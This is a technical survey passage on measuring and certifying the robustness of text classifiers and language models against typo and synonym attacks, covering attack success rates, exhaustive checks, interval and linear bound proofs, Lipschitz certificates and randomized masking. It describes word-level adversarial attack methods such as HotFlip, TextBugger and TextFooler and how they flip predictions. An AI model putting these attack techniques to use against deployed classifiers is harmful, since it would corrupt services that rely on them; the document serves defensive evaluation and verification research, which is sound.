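The same classifier can resist one attack and fail under another. Li and colleagues used film reviews to test DeepWordBug and TextBugger on ten sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial services. TheySay looked the most robust of the ten under DeepWordBug, which succeeded on only 9.5% of reviews while altering a tenth of the words. TextBugger succeeded against TheySay on 94.3% of reviews while altering 4.1% of the words. Against IBM's service, DeepWordBug succeeded on 34.5% of reviews and TextBugger on 97.1%.

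*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar spread for one BERT classifier of film-review sentences. Four attacks succeeded on 41.3%, 72.4%, 90.0% and 93.5% of the sentences, and the most successful attack changed only one word in each. The four attacks permit different changes, so their success rates don't measure search quality alone. Still, a tester who ran only the weakest attack would have concluded that the classifier withstood attack on most sentences.

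Testing a model on texts that were altered to fool another model is an even weaker test. In Jin and colleagues' tests, BERT correctly classified 88% to 90% of the film reviews that had fooled two older networks. When TextFooler attacked BERT directly, its accuracy fell to 13.6%.

### What a failed search leaves open

Accuracy under attack can be far higher than true robust accuracy because, as *Robust Encodings* (2020) notes, the attack's search may miss allowed perturbations that cause errors. A more thorough search can lower the measured accuracy, but the figure is a guarantee only if the search covers every allowed perturbation.

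A greedy attack can fail even when the changes it is allowed to make could flip the prediction. Suppose a model prefers the correct label for a tweet by a margin of 1.0, and an attacker may change two words. Replacing "great" lowers the margin to 0.6, while replacing "crew" or "flight" alone lowers it only to 0.9. Replacing both "crew" and "flight" lowers it to −0.1 and flips the prediction, but any pair that includes "great" leaves it at 0.5. A greedy attack replaces "great" first because that lowers the margin most, and then finds no second change that flips the prediction. Beam search would find this flip by also keeping the version with "crew" replaced, but it can miss others when each change alone lowers the margin too little to be kept.

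Gradient attacks can also miss flips because the gradient gives a straight-line approximation that is accurate only for very small changes to a network's input, and replacing a letter or word is a larger change. The same approximation predicted failures poorly in Hu and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-32B.

Trying everything would close the gap, but the number of versions grows too fast. If a text has n letters and each may change to one fixed neighbour on the keyboard, the number of versions with up to k typos, counting the original, is

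1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters out of n. The largest set that Huang and colleagues met in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank had 206 versions with up to one typo, 21,116 with up to two and 1,436,026 with up to three. These figures fit a sentence with 205 replaceable letters. By the same formula, four typos would give it about 73 million versions and six about 99 billion.

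The number of synonym changes allowed usually has no such cap. Yoo and colleagues note that a text of W words with T substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. Twenty words with three substitutes each give about 1.1 trillion. At a billion versions a second, a computer would need about 300 trillion years to run a classifier on all 10³¹ versions of the median film review in Jia and colleagues' data.

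### Checking every version

Few experiments measure how much an attack misses, because checking every permitted version of a text is feasible only for small sets and fast networks. In one of the most complete experiments, Huang and colleagues tested three classifiers. Two read film-review sentences, one letter by letter and the other word by word. The third read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. They allowed up to three typos or three synonyms in the film reviews and up to two typos in the news. For every test text, they ran the HotFlip attack and then ran the classifier on every permitted version.

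They also trained each classifier in four ways. Normal training used only the original texts. Data augmentation and adversarial training both added an altered text x̃ for each original and minimised

½ J(x) + ½ J(x̃)

In data augmentation, x̃ is a random member of the perturbation set. In adversarial training, it is the most damaging version HotFlip can find against the current network. Verifiable training instead uses interval bounds to minimise a proven upper limit on the loss over the whole set.

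| Classifier and changes | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, up to 3 typos | Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | Data augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| | Verifiable | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews, up to 3 synonyms | Normal | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
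| | Data augmentation | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| | Verifiable | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| News, up to 2 typos | Normal | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | Data augmentation | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| | Verifiable | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The clearest example is the network adversarially trained against typos in film reviews. For about two thirds of the reviews on which it withstood HotFlip, some other permitted version of the review still made it predict wrongly. Its accuracy under attack was slightly higher than that of the verifiably trained network, but its true robust accuracy was 47 points lower, so choosing between them by attack results would have meant choosing the less robust network.

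Some of the missed errors came from tiny changes. In "you've seen them a million times", changing "seen" to "sern" turned a negative prediction positive. A tester could have found this flip by running the network on the 26 versions with a single typo. Changing "your" to "tour" in "choose your reaction" also flipped the prediction. Among the synonym substitutions, replacing "provides" with "gives" turned the prediction negative for a film of a kind that Hollywood "too rarely provides".

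For synonyms, the attack gave a nearly correct estimate of robustness. The adversarially trained network scored 76.8% under HotFlip and 74.6% under the exhaustive check, and none of the four gaps exceeded 2.2 points. The sets were much smaller, with at most 5,136 versions, so the attack had fewer versions to miss. Huang and colleagues found larger gaps where the sets were larger, but size can't be the only cause, because networks tested on identical sets had very different gaps. For typos in film reviews, the gap was 26 points after normal training and 49 after adversarial training.

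The network probably learned to resist the versions HotFlip tends to find, which would explain the 49 points. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under HotFlip by 38 points but its true robust accuracy by only 15.5. On news, the same training raised true robust accuracy by 16.5 points, more than the 10-point rise in accuracy under attack. Adversarial training can therefore improve true robustness, but accuracy under the attack used for training is a poor measure of how much.

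Each network had a single convolutional layer, which processes five or ten neighbouring symbols at a time, followed by one to three simpler layers. The networks that took letters as input learned them from scratch, without the broad training that helps a large language model recover a misspelled word from its context. The 49-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how large the gap would be for a current model. It was also measured with only one version of one attack, and a stronger search would have found more of the errors.

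Repeating the experiment on a large language model would be slow. At 100 versions a second, testing the sentence with 1,436,026 versions would take about four hours. Testing any number of short sentences would still not show whether predictions on long reviews are stable.

### Training against attacks

Other studies of adversarial training had to rely on attacks to measure its benefit, and they disagree about how large it is. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests on news stories, training on HotFlip's examples reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3% and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered text. Training on random letter changes reduced the success rate only to 95.6%. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to using a less thorough search in training than in the final test. To save time in training, they altered the most promising letters all at once,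 while the test attack ran a full beam search.

Results for synonyms are less encouraging. In a preliminary experiment, Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with TextFooler's examples, which raised BERT's accuracy under a new TextFooler attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on film-review sentences. Morris and colleagues, averaging over five training runs, found no significant change, whether the added examples came from TextFooler or from their stricter version of it.

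Data augmentation with random examples covers almost none of a large set of possible changes. On the long reviews that Jia and colleagues tested, it raised accuracy under attack from 8% to 35%, less than half the accuracy they achieved by training with proven bounds. Choosing the added examples more carefully can help. Xu and colleagues used gradients to pick single-word changes likely to cause errors, and their defence cut the success rate of their own attack by 30.4% on one classifier and 21.2% on another.

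A measured gain in robustness may shrink when someone designs a new attack. *SEP-Attack* (2026), which builds its altered texts on other models and transfers them to the target, outperformed earlier attacks against a BERT classifier trained with HotFlip examples. Against the SHIELD defence, it succeeded on 97.9% of film reviews, a reported improvement of 60.1%. If that means percentage points, the best earlier attack had succeeded on only about 38%, so the defence had seemed to protect most reviews.

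### What random testing can establish

Random testing avoids the blind spots of a particular search, and it supports a precise statistical statement. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 versions at random from the perturbation set and none of them flips. If a share p of the set flips the label, the probability of seeing no flip is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

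The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of the versions flip. For the sentence with 1,436,026 versions, that still allows about 4,300 flips. Doubling the number of draws only halves this limit. If exactly one version flipped, the tester would have to run about 1.36 million different versions, 95% of the set, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The statement also depends on how the tester draws the versions. In that set, 98.5% of the members have three typos and only 205 have one, because there are many more ways to choose three letters. About 87% of tests with 1,000 uniform draws would include no single-typo version, although single typos are the kind most people make. A better test would check all the small changes and sample the rest. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) follows a similar plan for attacks. It tries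 every permitted one-character change until one flips the prediction, and uses a greedy search only for larger changes. If none of the permitted one-character changes flips the prediction, the search has proved that the prediction is stable over that set.

### When attacks and random tests are enough

Defenders of empirical testing can reply that users often don't need a guarantee, and that often no one can provide one. An attack requires no special training of the model and no particular architecture, and it can run on a commercial service whose internals are secret. It is also quick. TextBugger took less than five seconds per review, on average, to fool Amazon's sentiment service, changing 1.2% of the words.

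An attack can find real faults. People correctly recognised 94.9% of TextBugger's altered texts, and after Li and colleagues reported their findings, the companies said they would fix the problems. A proof can't expose faults in this way, because a failed proof doesn't produce a text that the developer can inspect.

The worst case may also matter little where nobody is attacking. Li and colleagues compared TextBugger with random changes on three simple classifiers. Altering a random tenth of the words succeeded on 0.8% to 2.7% of texts, while TextBugger succeeded on 80% to 95% and usually altered fewer words. An airline that sorts complaints by sentiment will mostly meet errors of the random kind. If only one in a million versions of a complaint flips the label, and customers are no more likely to type that version than any other, the airline will probably never see it. A trading firm can't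 assume the same, because an attacker may search for that version deliberately.

In *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured the average effect of everyday input changes. They put random misspellings, swapped words and synonyms into 1,000 open questions and had a separate model score the helpfulness of the answers. For Llama 2 Chat with 70 billion parameters, misspellings lowered the average score by 4.7% at the lightest of three levels, which altered 10% of the question, and by 21.5% at the heaviest, which altered 33%. Synonyms never lowered it by more than 2.7%. The model is old, and the scores measure the quality of long answers rather than how often a prediction flips. Still, a developer can see from the comparison that spelling deserves attention before synonyms, which a worst-case figure for either would not show.

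Even a low flip rate can change many labels. The test with 1,000 draws could only rule out rates above 0.3%, and at that rate a service that labels a million misspelled tweets a day would change 3,000 labels. A company counting opinions about its products might accept that, particularly if the errors went in both directions. It would be harder to accept if each label decided whether a complaint reached a member of staff.

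## How can stability be proved by bounding a network's internal values?

When a text has too many permitted versions to run one by one, a verifier can instead calculate limits on every value that the network could compute for any of them. If the correct label still scores highest under the least favourable values within those limits, no permitted version can change the prediction. The simplest calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. However, limits that take little computation are often too wide to prove anything, especially if the network was not trained for this kind of proof.

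### A two-word tweet

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. Suppose a tweet reads "great crew", and the permitted substitutes are "superb" for "great" and "staff" for "crew". A toy classifier represents each word by two numbers:

great = (3, 1), superb = (2, 2), crew = (1, 0), staff = (0, 1)

It adds the two words' vectors to get a pair (a, b), then computes two intermediate values and a score for each label:

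h₁ = max(0, a + b − 2) and h₂ = max(0, a − b)

positive = 2h₁ and negative = h₂

The original tweet gives a = 4 and b = 1, so it scores 6 for positive and 3 for negative. The proof that this label is stable has four steps:

1. For each word, find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over the permitted words. These ranges form a box around the word vectors. For "great" and "superb", the box runs from 2 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 2 in the second.
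2. Push the ranges through each linear step. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the low end of every term with a positive weight and the high end of every term with a negative weight. The upper limit does the reverse.
3. Apply the activation function, here max(0, ·), to both ends of each range. This works because the function never decreases.
4. Certify the prediction if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

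| Quantity | Range if only "crew" may change | Range if both words may change | Values for the four actual texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| b | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| h₁ | 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| h₂ | 1 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0, 1 or 3 |
| Positive score | 4 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| Negative score | 1 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0, 1 or 3 |

If only "crew" may change, the positive score is at least 4 and the negative score at most 3, so the label must stay positive. If both words may change, the lowest positive score is 2 and the highest negative score is 3, so the proof fails, even though all four texts are positive by at least 3 (last column).

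Language models also multiply uncertain quantities together and use softmax, a function that turns scores into weights adding up to 1. Jia and colleagues derived interval rules for both. For a product, multiply the ends of the two ranges in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest results. For softmax, the largest possible weight of item c is

exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(l_j))

where u_c is the upper limit on the score of c, and the sum runs over the lower limits l_j of all the other scores. Exchanging the upper and lower limits gives the smallest possible weight.

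### Why the ranges are too wide

In the failed proof, the calculated margin was 2 − 3 = −1, which is 4 below the smallest real margin of 3. Half of this shortfall comes from the box. The box for "great" and "superb" has a corner at (2, 1), which combines the first coordinate of "superb" with the second coordinate of "great" and doesn't match the vector of any permitted word. A proof over the box has to cover such points too. The smallest margin over the range of a and b is 1, at a = 2 and b = 1, but no version of the tweet lies at that point.

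The other half arises because interval arithmetic treats quantities as independent even when they depend on the same input. The lowest positive score requires a = 2 and the highest negative score requires a = 4, so the two scores cannot occur together. Similarly, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1.

Linear bounds reduce the second problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the best-known version, CROWN, which expresses each limit as a formula in the original inputs so that terms can cancel. In the tweet, a − b lies between −1 and 3, and over that range h₂ never rises above the straight line 0.75(a − b + 1). The margin is therefore at least

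2(a + b − 2) − 0.75(a − b + 1) = 1.25a + 2.75b − 4.75

The smallest value of this formula, at a = 2 and b = 1, is 0.5. That is above zero, so linear bounds certify the tweet that plain intervals could not.

A better-fitting shape reduces the first problem. If an attacker may change at most δ words of a long text, a box around every word's substitutes also covers texts in which all the words have changed. Huang and colleagues instead take each version with a single change, move it to δ times its distance from the original, and enclose only the region that these points span. For the tweet with two changes allowed, both moved points are at a = 2 and b = 3. Since a + b is 5 both there and at the original, the positive score is 6 throughout the region, and the proof succeeds.

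### Depth and attention

Excess width grows from layer to layer because each layer starts from the ranges the previous one produced. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Adding the two outputs gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. Ten such layers would multiply the inputs by 32, while intervals would allow a factor of 1,024. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested image classifiers using intervals instead of linear bounds for some of the intermediate values, the final limits moved by 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by at least 750 in a six-layer one.

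Attention multiplies uncertain quantities together. The score for a pair of words multiplies a "query" vector from one by a "key" vector from the other. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is a weighted average of "value" vectors. Suppose two words have scores between 0 and 1 and both have the value 2. Their weighted average is 2 whatever the weights are. But interval bounds let each weight vary from 0.27 to 0.73 independently of the other, so the computed average ranges from 1.08 to 2.92.

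Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, traces the difficulty of certifying attention to the product of query and key rather than to softmax, the cause often given in verification work. If the vectors vary within boxes and the query varies too, finding the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP. If the query is fixed, or if the inputs come from a list of permitted tokens, the exact worst case for one head can be computed efficiently. The result for token lists suits the first layer, where each vector still belongs to one token, whereas later layers receive vectors that mix information from several tokens.

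Ataei also points out that existing verifiers for attention give no guarantee of how loose their limits are. Ataei's method guarantees that when the permitted movement halves, the possible error in its limits falls to about a quarter. In tests on the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, the method's limits were tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each test covered one head and small movements of the vectors entering it, so the results do not certify any prediction of the whole model.

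### Training against the bound

Since the width of the ranges depends on the network's weights, training can make them narrower. Jia and colleagues trained networks to minimise

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the loss over all permitted versions

where κ sets the importance of the second term. Interval bound propagation supplies the upper limit at every training step. Training began with boxes shrunk almost to the original word vectors and then widened them gradually. Starting with full-sized boxes lowered certified accuracy by five percentage points.

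The table shows results for a small convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB film reviews, in which every word could change to any of its listed substitutes. The attack was a genetic algorithm that kept 60 altered versions of a review and repeatedly changed and recombined them.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
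| Against the bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

This result and Huang and colleagues' work of the same year founded the approach in text classification. Training against the bound made the network much harder to attack and also made its robustness measurable. The third network's true robust accuracy on these reviews lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, while the second's could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Intervals proved almost nothing about the normally trained network in the first row, which suggests that existing models will be hard to certify this way.

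This training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% on its training reviews, less than the normally trained network achieved on new ones, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long. But certifying 1,000 reviews took only five seconds, compared with more than three hours for the attack.

After training against the bound, the network failed mostly on reviews it was already unsure about. In 92% of successful attacks on the normally trained network, that network had given the correct label a probability above 70% before the review was changed. For the network trained against the bound, the share was 14%. In one attack on the normally trained network, changing "found a movie worse than" to "discovered a movie worse than" switched the label from negative to positive.

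Jia and colleagues trained a layer that adjusts the word vectors before the boxes go around them, so that the boxes can fit closely. Without that adjustment, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy. They also considered giving every word and its substitutes the same vector, so that no substitution could change anything. They found that this would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary through chains of near-synonyms, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

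### Certificates from limited sensitivity

A proven upper limit on a network's sensitivity, called a Lipschitz constant if it holds for every input, turns the margin between the two leading labels into a certificate. If each edit can change the margin by at most G, then

certified radius = margin / G, rounded down

With a margin of 2.6 and G = 1, no two edits can flip the label.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues built LipsLev, the first method of this kind for edit distance. Intervals work poorly for typos that add or remove letters because they require every version of the text to have the same length. Even without insertions and deletions, any character could appear at any position, so the box would contain every text of that length. LipsLev instead bounds each layer's sensitivity and multiplies the bounds together. Inside the network, where the data are vectors, it uses an extension of edit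 distance in which replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors, and inserting one adds its length. During training, the method divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at or below 1.

The networks processed text letter by letter and had one convolutional layer. The version for news stories had about 150,000 weights. The following results are for the most accurate network on AG-News, a set of news stories on four topics. Its clean accuracy was 74.8%.

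| Measure | Up to 1 edit | Up to 2 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 62.2% | 46.5% |
| True robust accuracy, from running every version | 62.1% | Too slow to compute |
| Certified by intervals | 29.1% | Not possible |
| Certified by LipsLev | 38.8% | 13.9% |

LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per story, while each of the alternatives took half a minute. But it failed to certify more than a third of the stories on which the network was robust to one edit. The attack measured robustness at that distance almost exactly, so nearly all the remaining gap between empirical and certified robustness came from the proof.

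Certified accuracy also needs a baseline. With four equally common topics, a classifier that always gave the same answer would have a certified accuracy of about 25% at any number of edits, more than LipsLev's 13.9% at two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues penalised sensitivity too heavily in one experiment on film-review sentences and got a nearly constant classifier, with a certified accuracy of 55.7% at one edit. Their useful networks had a certified accuracy of only 7% to 11% on the same validation sentences, with clean accuracy of 63% to 67%. Without any limit on sensitivity, clean accuracy was 86% to 89% and certified accuracy was zero. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% on IMDB, well above the 50% that a constant answer would score.

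*Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 tutorial on the approach in image recognition, calls LipsLev a first step into language. Extending the approach to transformers, the attention-based networks behind large language models, is much harder. According to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), attention has no Lipschitz constant unless the size of its inputs is limited, and even then the constant grows with the square root of the text's length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a low constant is itself a limitation, because some tasks need attention to switch sharply from one word to another and a low constant prevents this.

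*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reports that a transformer with 145 million parameters, trained to predict internet text, reached 21% accuracy when its Lipschitz limit was kept below 10. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model raised the limit to 10²⁶⁴. At that value, a margin of 10 would prove stability only against movements smaller than 10⁻²⁶³, which is too small to cover any change of word. The model's real sensitivity may be far lower, because multiplying the limits of many layers assumes that the worst case occurs in all of them at once.

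Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, refine the idea by limiting curvature too, meaning how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. If δⱼ is the change in input coordinate j, then the change in an output is at most

Σ Mⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

where Mⱼ limits the first derivatives and Tⱼₖ, an entry in a "growth bound tensor", limits the second derivatives. Training penalises both. The experiments used small convolutional and recurrent networks, film reviews and questions from Yahoo! Answers, and up to eight substitutes per word.

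The inequality could certify individual predictions, but the headline "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on the Yahoo questions is accuracy under an attack, measured only on questions that the network answered correctly beforehand. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so the network still answered about 57% of all questions correctly under the attack. An earlier method that limits only first derivatives had 72.8% clean accuracy and 67.3% under the same attack, or about 49% of all questions. The improvement is therefore about 8 points, not the reported 23.4. On film reviews, the same calculation gives 73% for the new convolutional network and 76% for the earlier one.

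### How far proofs reach into transformers

For transformers that train in the ordinary way, verifiers mostly rely on linear bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten these bounds for the products inside attention. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then q × k can exceed neither q nor k. Either limit is valid, and which of them is tighter varies from point to point. A method from 2020 always uses the same one. Liu and colleagues use the mixture

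q × k ≤ (1 − α)q + αk

and choose α between 0 and 1 for each product, either by a quick rule or by repeated adjustments that raise the proven margin.

The experiments used sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, on film-review sentences and Yelp reviews. In each test, the vector of one word could move up to a distance ε in any direction, and the verifier searched for the largest ε it could prove safe. On six-layer models, that distance was up to 3.6 times as large with repeated adjustment as with the older method. The average time on film-review sentences rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. One-layer models gained little because they had less accumulated width to remove.

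These results are distances, so they cannot be compared with the certified accuracies of Jia and colleagues, which are shares of texts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region within distance ε of a word may contain few meaningful words. If it contains none of the word's synonyms, the proof is correct but does not cover synonym substitution. Liu and colleagues suggest combining their verifier with regions that enclose real substitutes, as Jia and colleagues' boxes do.

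Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, applied verification to a model the size of GPT-2 small by changing the model and narrowing the claim. The task was to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a text. Somani simplified softmax and the activation function, removed a hard-to-verify normalisation step, and replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs. The verifier then checked a path through one ordinary layer and one of these programs, which took 67 seconds. It proved that, on all 1,280 listed prompts, the path chooses correctly and the choice stays the same if each coordinate of the final internal vector changes by up to 0.01.

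The proof covers such changes to the final vector, but a typo changes the first layer's input, and the proof does not establish how far the final vector would then move. It also does not cover the original model. When Somani switched off the two heads first selected for replacement, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another way of doing the task. On the closely related task of matching square and curly brackets, the path gave an exact result only when it included all 144 heads. Somani concludes that at this scale researchers have to build the object they want to verify.

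### Obstacles to certifying larger models

Current language models have billions of parameters and dozens of layers. Hardware is a less serious obstacle to certifying them than loose bounds on their internal values. Vorobyov and Ilyushin checked a network with one hidden layer and about 1.1 billion weights, on 2,048 inputs at a time. The weights took up about 4 gigabytes, but verification needed nearly 27 gigabytes of memory. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory needed on each, so more hardware can help with this problem, but it cannot tighten the bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that their most memory-efficient method gave looser bounds in deeper networks, because it relied on intervals for part of the calculation.

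Training against the bound narrowed the ranges in small networks, but a large language model would take several times the usual computation to train this way and would probably be less capable. Jia and colleagues' model lost eight points of clean accuracy on a two-way sentiment task. Newhouse and colleagues' results suggest that the loss could be much greater for a model that predicts general text, although they limited sensitivity to all inputs, which is stricter than requiring stability under listed synonyms.

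Typos pose a separate difficulty because they can change the number of tokens, and interval methods need the original and perturbed texts to match position by position. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name the tokenizer as one of the main barriers to extending LipsLev to transformers. They also note that transformers reading single characters classify text poorly, so removing the tokenizer would not be enough.

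All these methods also need the network's weights, so if a model runs only on its developer's servers, nobody else can calculate the ranges. An outsider can still send texts and read the answers, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* notes that verifying a set of inputs with only this access takes, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the set's size.

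## How can stability be certified from a model's answers alone?

Randomized smoothing, a method adapted from image recognition, builds a classifier with provable stability from a model's labels alone, without access to its weights. The user makes many randomly altered copies of a text, has the model label each one, and takes a majority vote. An attacker who changes a few words can affect only a limited share of the votes, so a large enough majority will survive. The certificate covers the result of the vote, not the model's answer to the unaltered text.

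### Why a large majority survives a few changes

Random masking is the simplest version. For a text of n words, it works as follows:

1. Choose s of the n words at random and keep them. Replace every other word with a marker showing only that a word is missing.
2. Have the model label this masked copy.
3. Repeat with new random choices, and return the label with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker replaces d words before the text enters this procedure. If the s kept words include none of the d changed ones, the masks hide every change. The masked copy is then identical to one from the original text, so the model labels it the same way. There are C(n, s) ways to choose the kept words and C(n − d, s) ways to choose only unchanged words. The probability that a copy shows at least one changed word is therefore

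D = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

Only these copies can produce different votes. In the worst case, all of them voted for the winning label before the attack and none does afterwards, so no label's share of the vote can move by more than D. If there are two labels and the winner's share on the original text is p, the winner must keep its majority whenever

p − D > 1/2

The largest d that satisfies this condition is the certified radius. The condition also suffices for three or more labels, because a label with more than half the votes wins no matter how the others split the rest.

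This argument assumes nothing about the model's design or the attacker's method. The replacements can be synonyms, opposites or nonsense. A misspelled word counts as one changed word however many letters are wrong, provided the typo doesn't add or remove a space. The masking happens before the model's tokenizer splits the text, so the argument also covers typos that change the number of tokens, which interval methods cannot handle.

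### A 20-word tweet

The table gives D for a tweet of 20 words.

| Words changed | D with 6 words kept | D with 2 words kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

Suppose the model receives six words at a time and 95% of its votes are for "positive". One changed word leaves at least 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 of the votes, which is still a majority. Two changed words could leave only 0.43, so the certified radius is 1. Even a unanimous vote would not raise the radius, because D for two changes is above one half.

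If the model sees only two of the 20 words, a share of 0.95 would give a radius of 5. But those two words will often be something like "the" and "on", and the model will have to guess. A more plausible share of 0.75 gives a radius of 2, since two changes leave at least 0.555 and three could leave 0.466, which is less than half. Keeping fewer words hides more of the attacker's changes, but it also hides more of the evidence the model needs. Very short texts can be impossible to certify this way. If a text has two words and the model sees one of them, a single change can affect half the votes, so no majority is large enough.

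### Counting the votes

With two words kept, the tweet has only 190 masked copies, and the model could label them all. With six kept, it has 38,760, and longer texts have far too many to label. In practice, the user draws a random sample and calculates a lower limit on p. As in the earlier calculation for 1,000 random versions without a flip, after 1,000 unanimous votes the user can say with 95% confidence that p is at least about 0.997.

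When the vote is split, the Clopper–Pearson method sets the lower limit in the same way, at the true share that would produce a result at least this high only 5% of the time. For 810 votes out of 1,000, the limit is about 0.79. The 20-word tweet with six words kept needs a limit above 0.80 to be certified against one change, so it gets no certificate, although a true share of 0.81 would be enough.

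Experimenters usually use one sample of votes to pick the winning label and another to estimate its share, because using the same votes for both would tend to overestimate the share of whichever label happened to be ahead. Certifying a text takes thousands of runs of the model. Using the classifier also takes many runs. At 1,000 votes per tweet, a service that labels a million tweets a day would run its model a billion times a day.

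### RanMASK

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied random masking to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that had learned language partly by guessing masked words. Their method, RanMASK, included further training on masked texts. They tested it on 1,000 news stories from the four-topic AG News dataset and 1,000 film-review sentences from SST-2, the positive-or-negative version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They used 1,000 votes to classify each text and another 5,000 to certify it at 95% confidence.

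| Words masked | AG News: accuracy | Median radius | SST-2: accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | None |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | Not given | Not given |

Misclassified texts count as failures in the median, so a median radius of 5 means certified accuracy at five changed words is at least 50%. A classifier that always gave the same answer would reach about 25% certified accuracy on AG News but about 50% on SST-2, so a median radius of 2 is less impressive on SST-2.

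Masking makes sentiment hard to classify because it often depends on one or two words. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text whose only positive word is "love". When the procedure masks more than half the words, most copies no longer contain "love". A news story usually has many words that reveal its topic, and a few of them are enough to identify it.

These radii come from a more lenient condition than the one derived above:

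p − βD > 1/2

Here β is the winning label's share among the masked copies that show at least one changed position. For any one set of positions the reasoning is sound, because those copies contributed exactly βD to the winner's share and an attacker cannot remove more than that. But the attacker chooses the positions, and the defender doesn't know them. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by averaging over 200 random sets of positions. The average was almost identical to p, so they used p in place of β from then on.

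That agreement is a mathematical identity. Every masked copy leaves the same number of words visible, so a randomly placed change is equally likely to appear in any of them, and the average of β over all possible positions is exactly p. The agreement gives no information about β at the positions an attacker would pick.

The lenient condition can pass a prediction that a single word change flips. For the 20-word tweet, with six words kept and a winning share of 0.75, the condition gives 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.525, so the tweet passes for one change. But suppose the model returns "positive" on every copy that shows "love" and "negative" on every copy that shows the attacker's replacement. Replacing "love" then moves 0.30 of the votes and leaves "positive" with 0.45, so the label flips.

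A strict certificate requires β = 1. For a 43-word news story with four words kept, this requirement raises the share needed to withstand five changes from 0.84 to 0.90. Many of RanMASK's certificates would probably pass the stricter test, but the published radii are not worst-case guarantees. *MaskPure* (2024), another masking method, uses the same approximation. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank texts.

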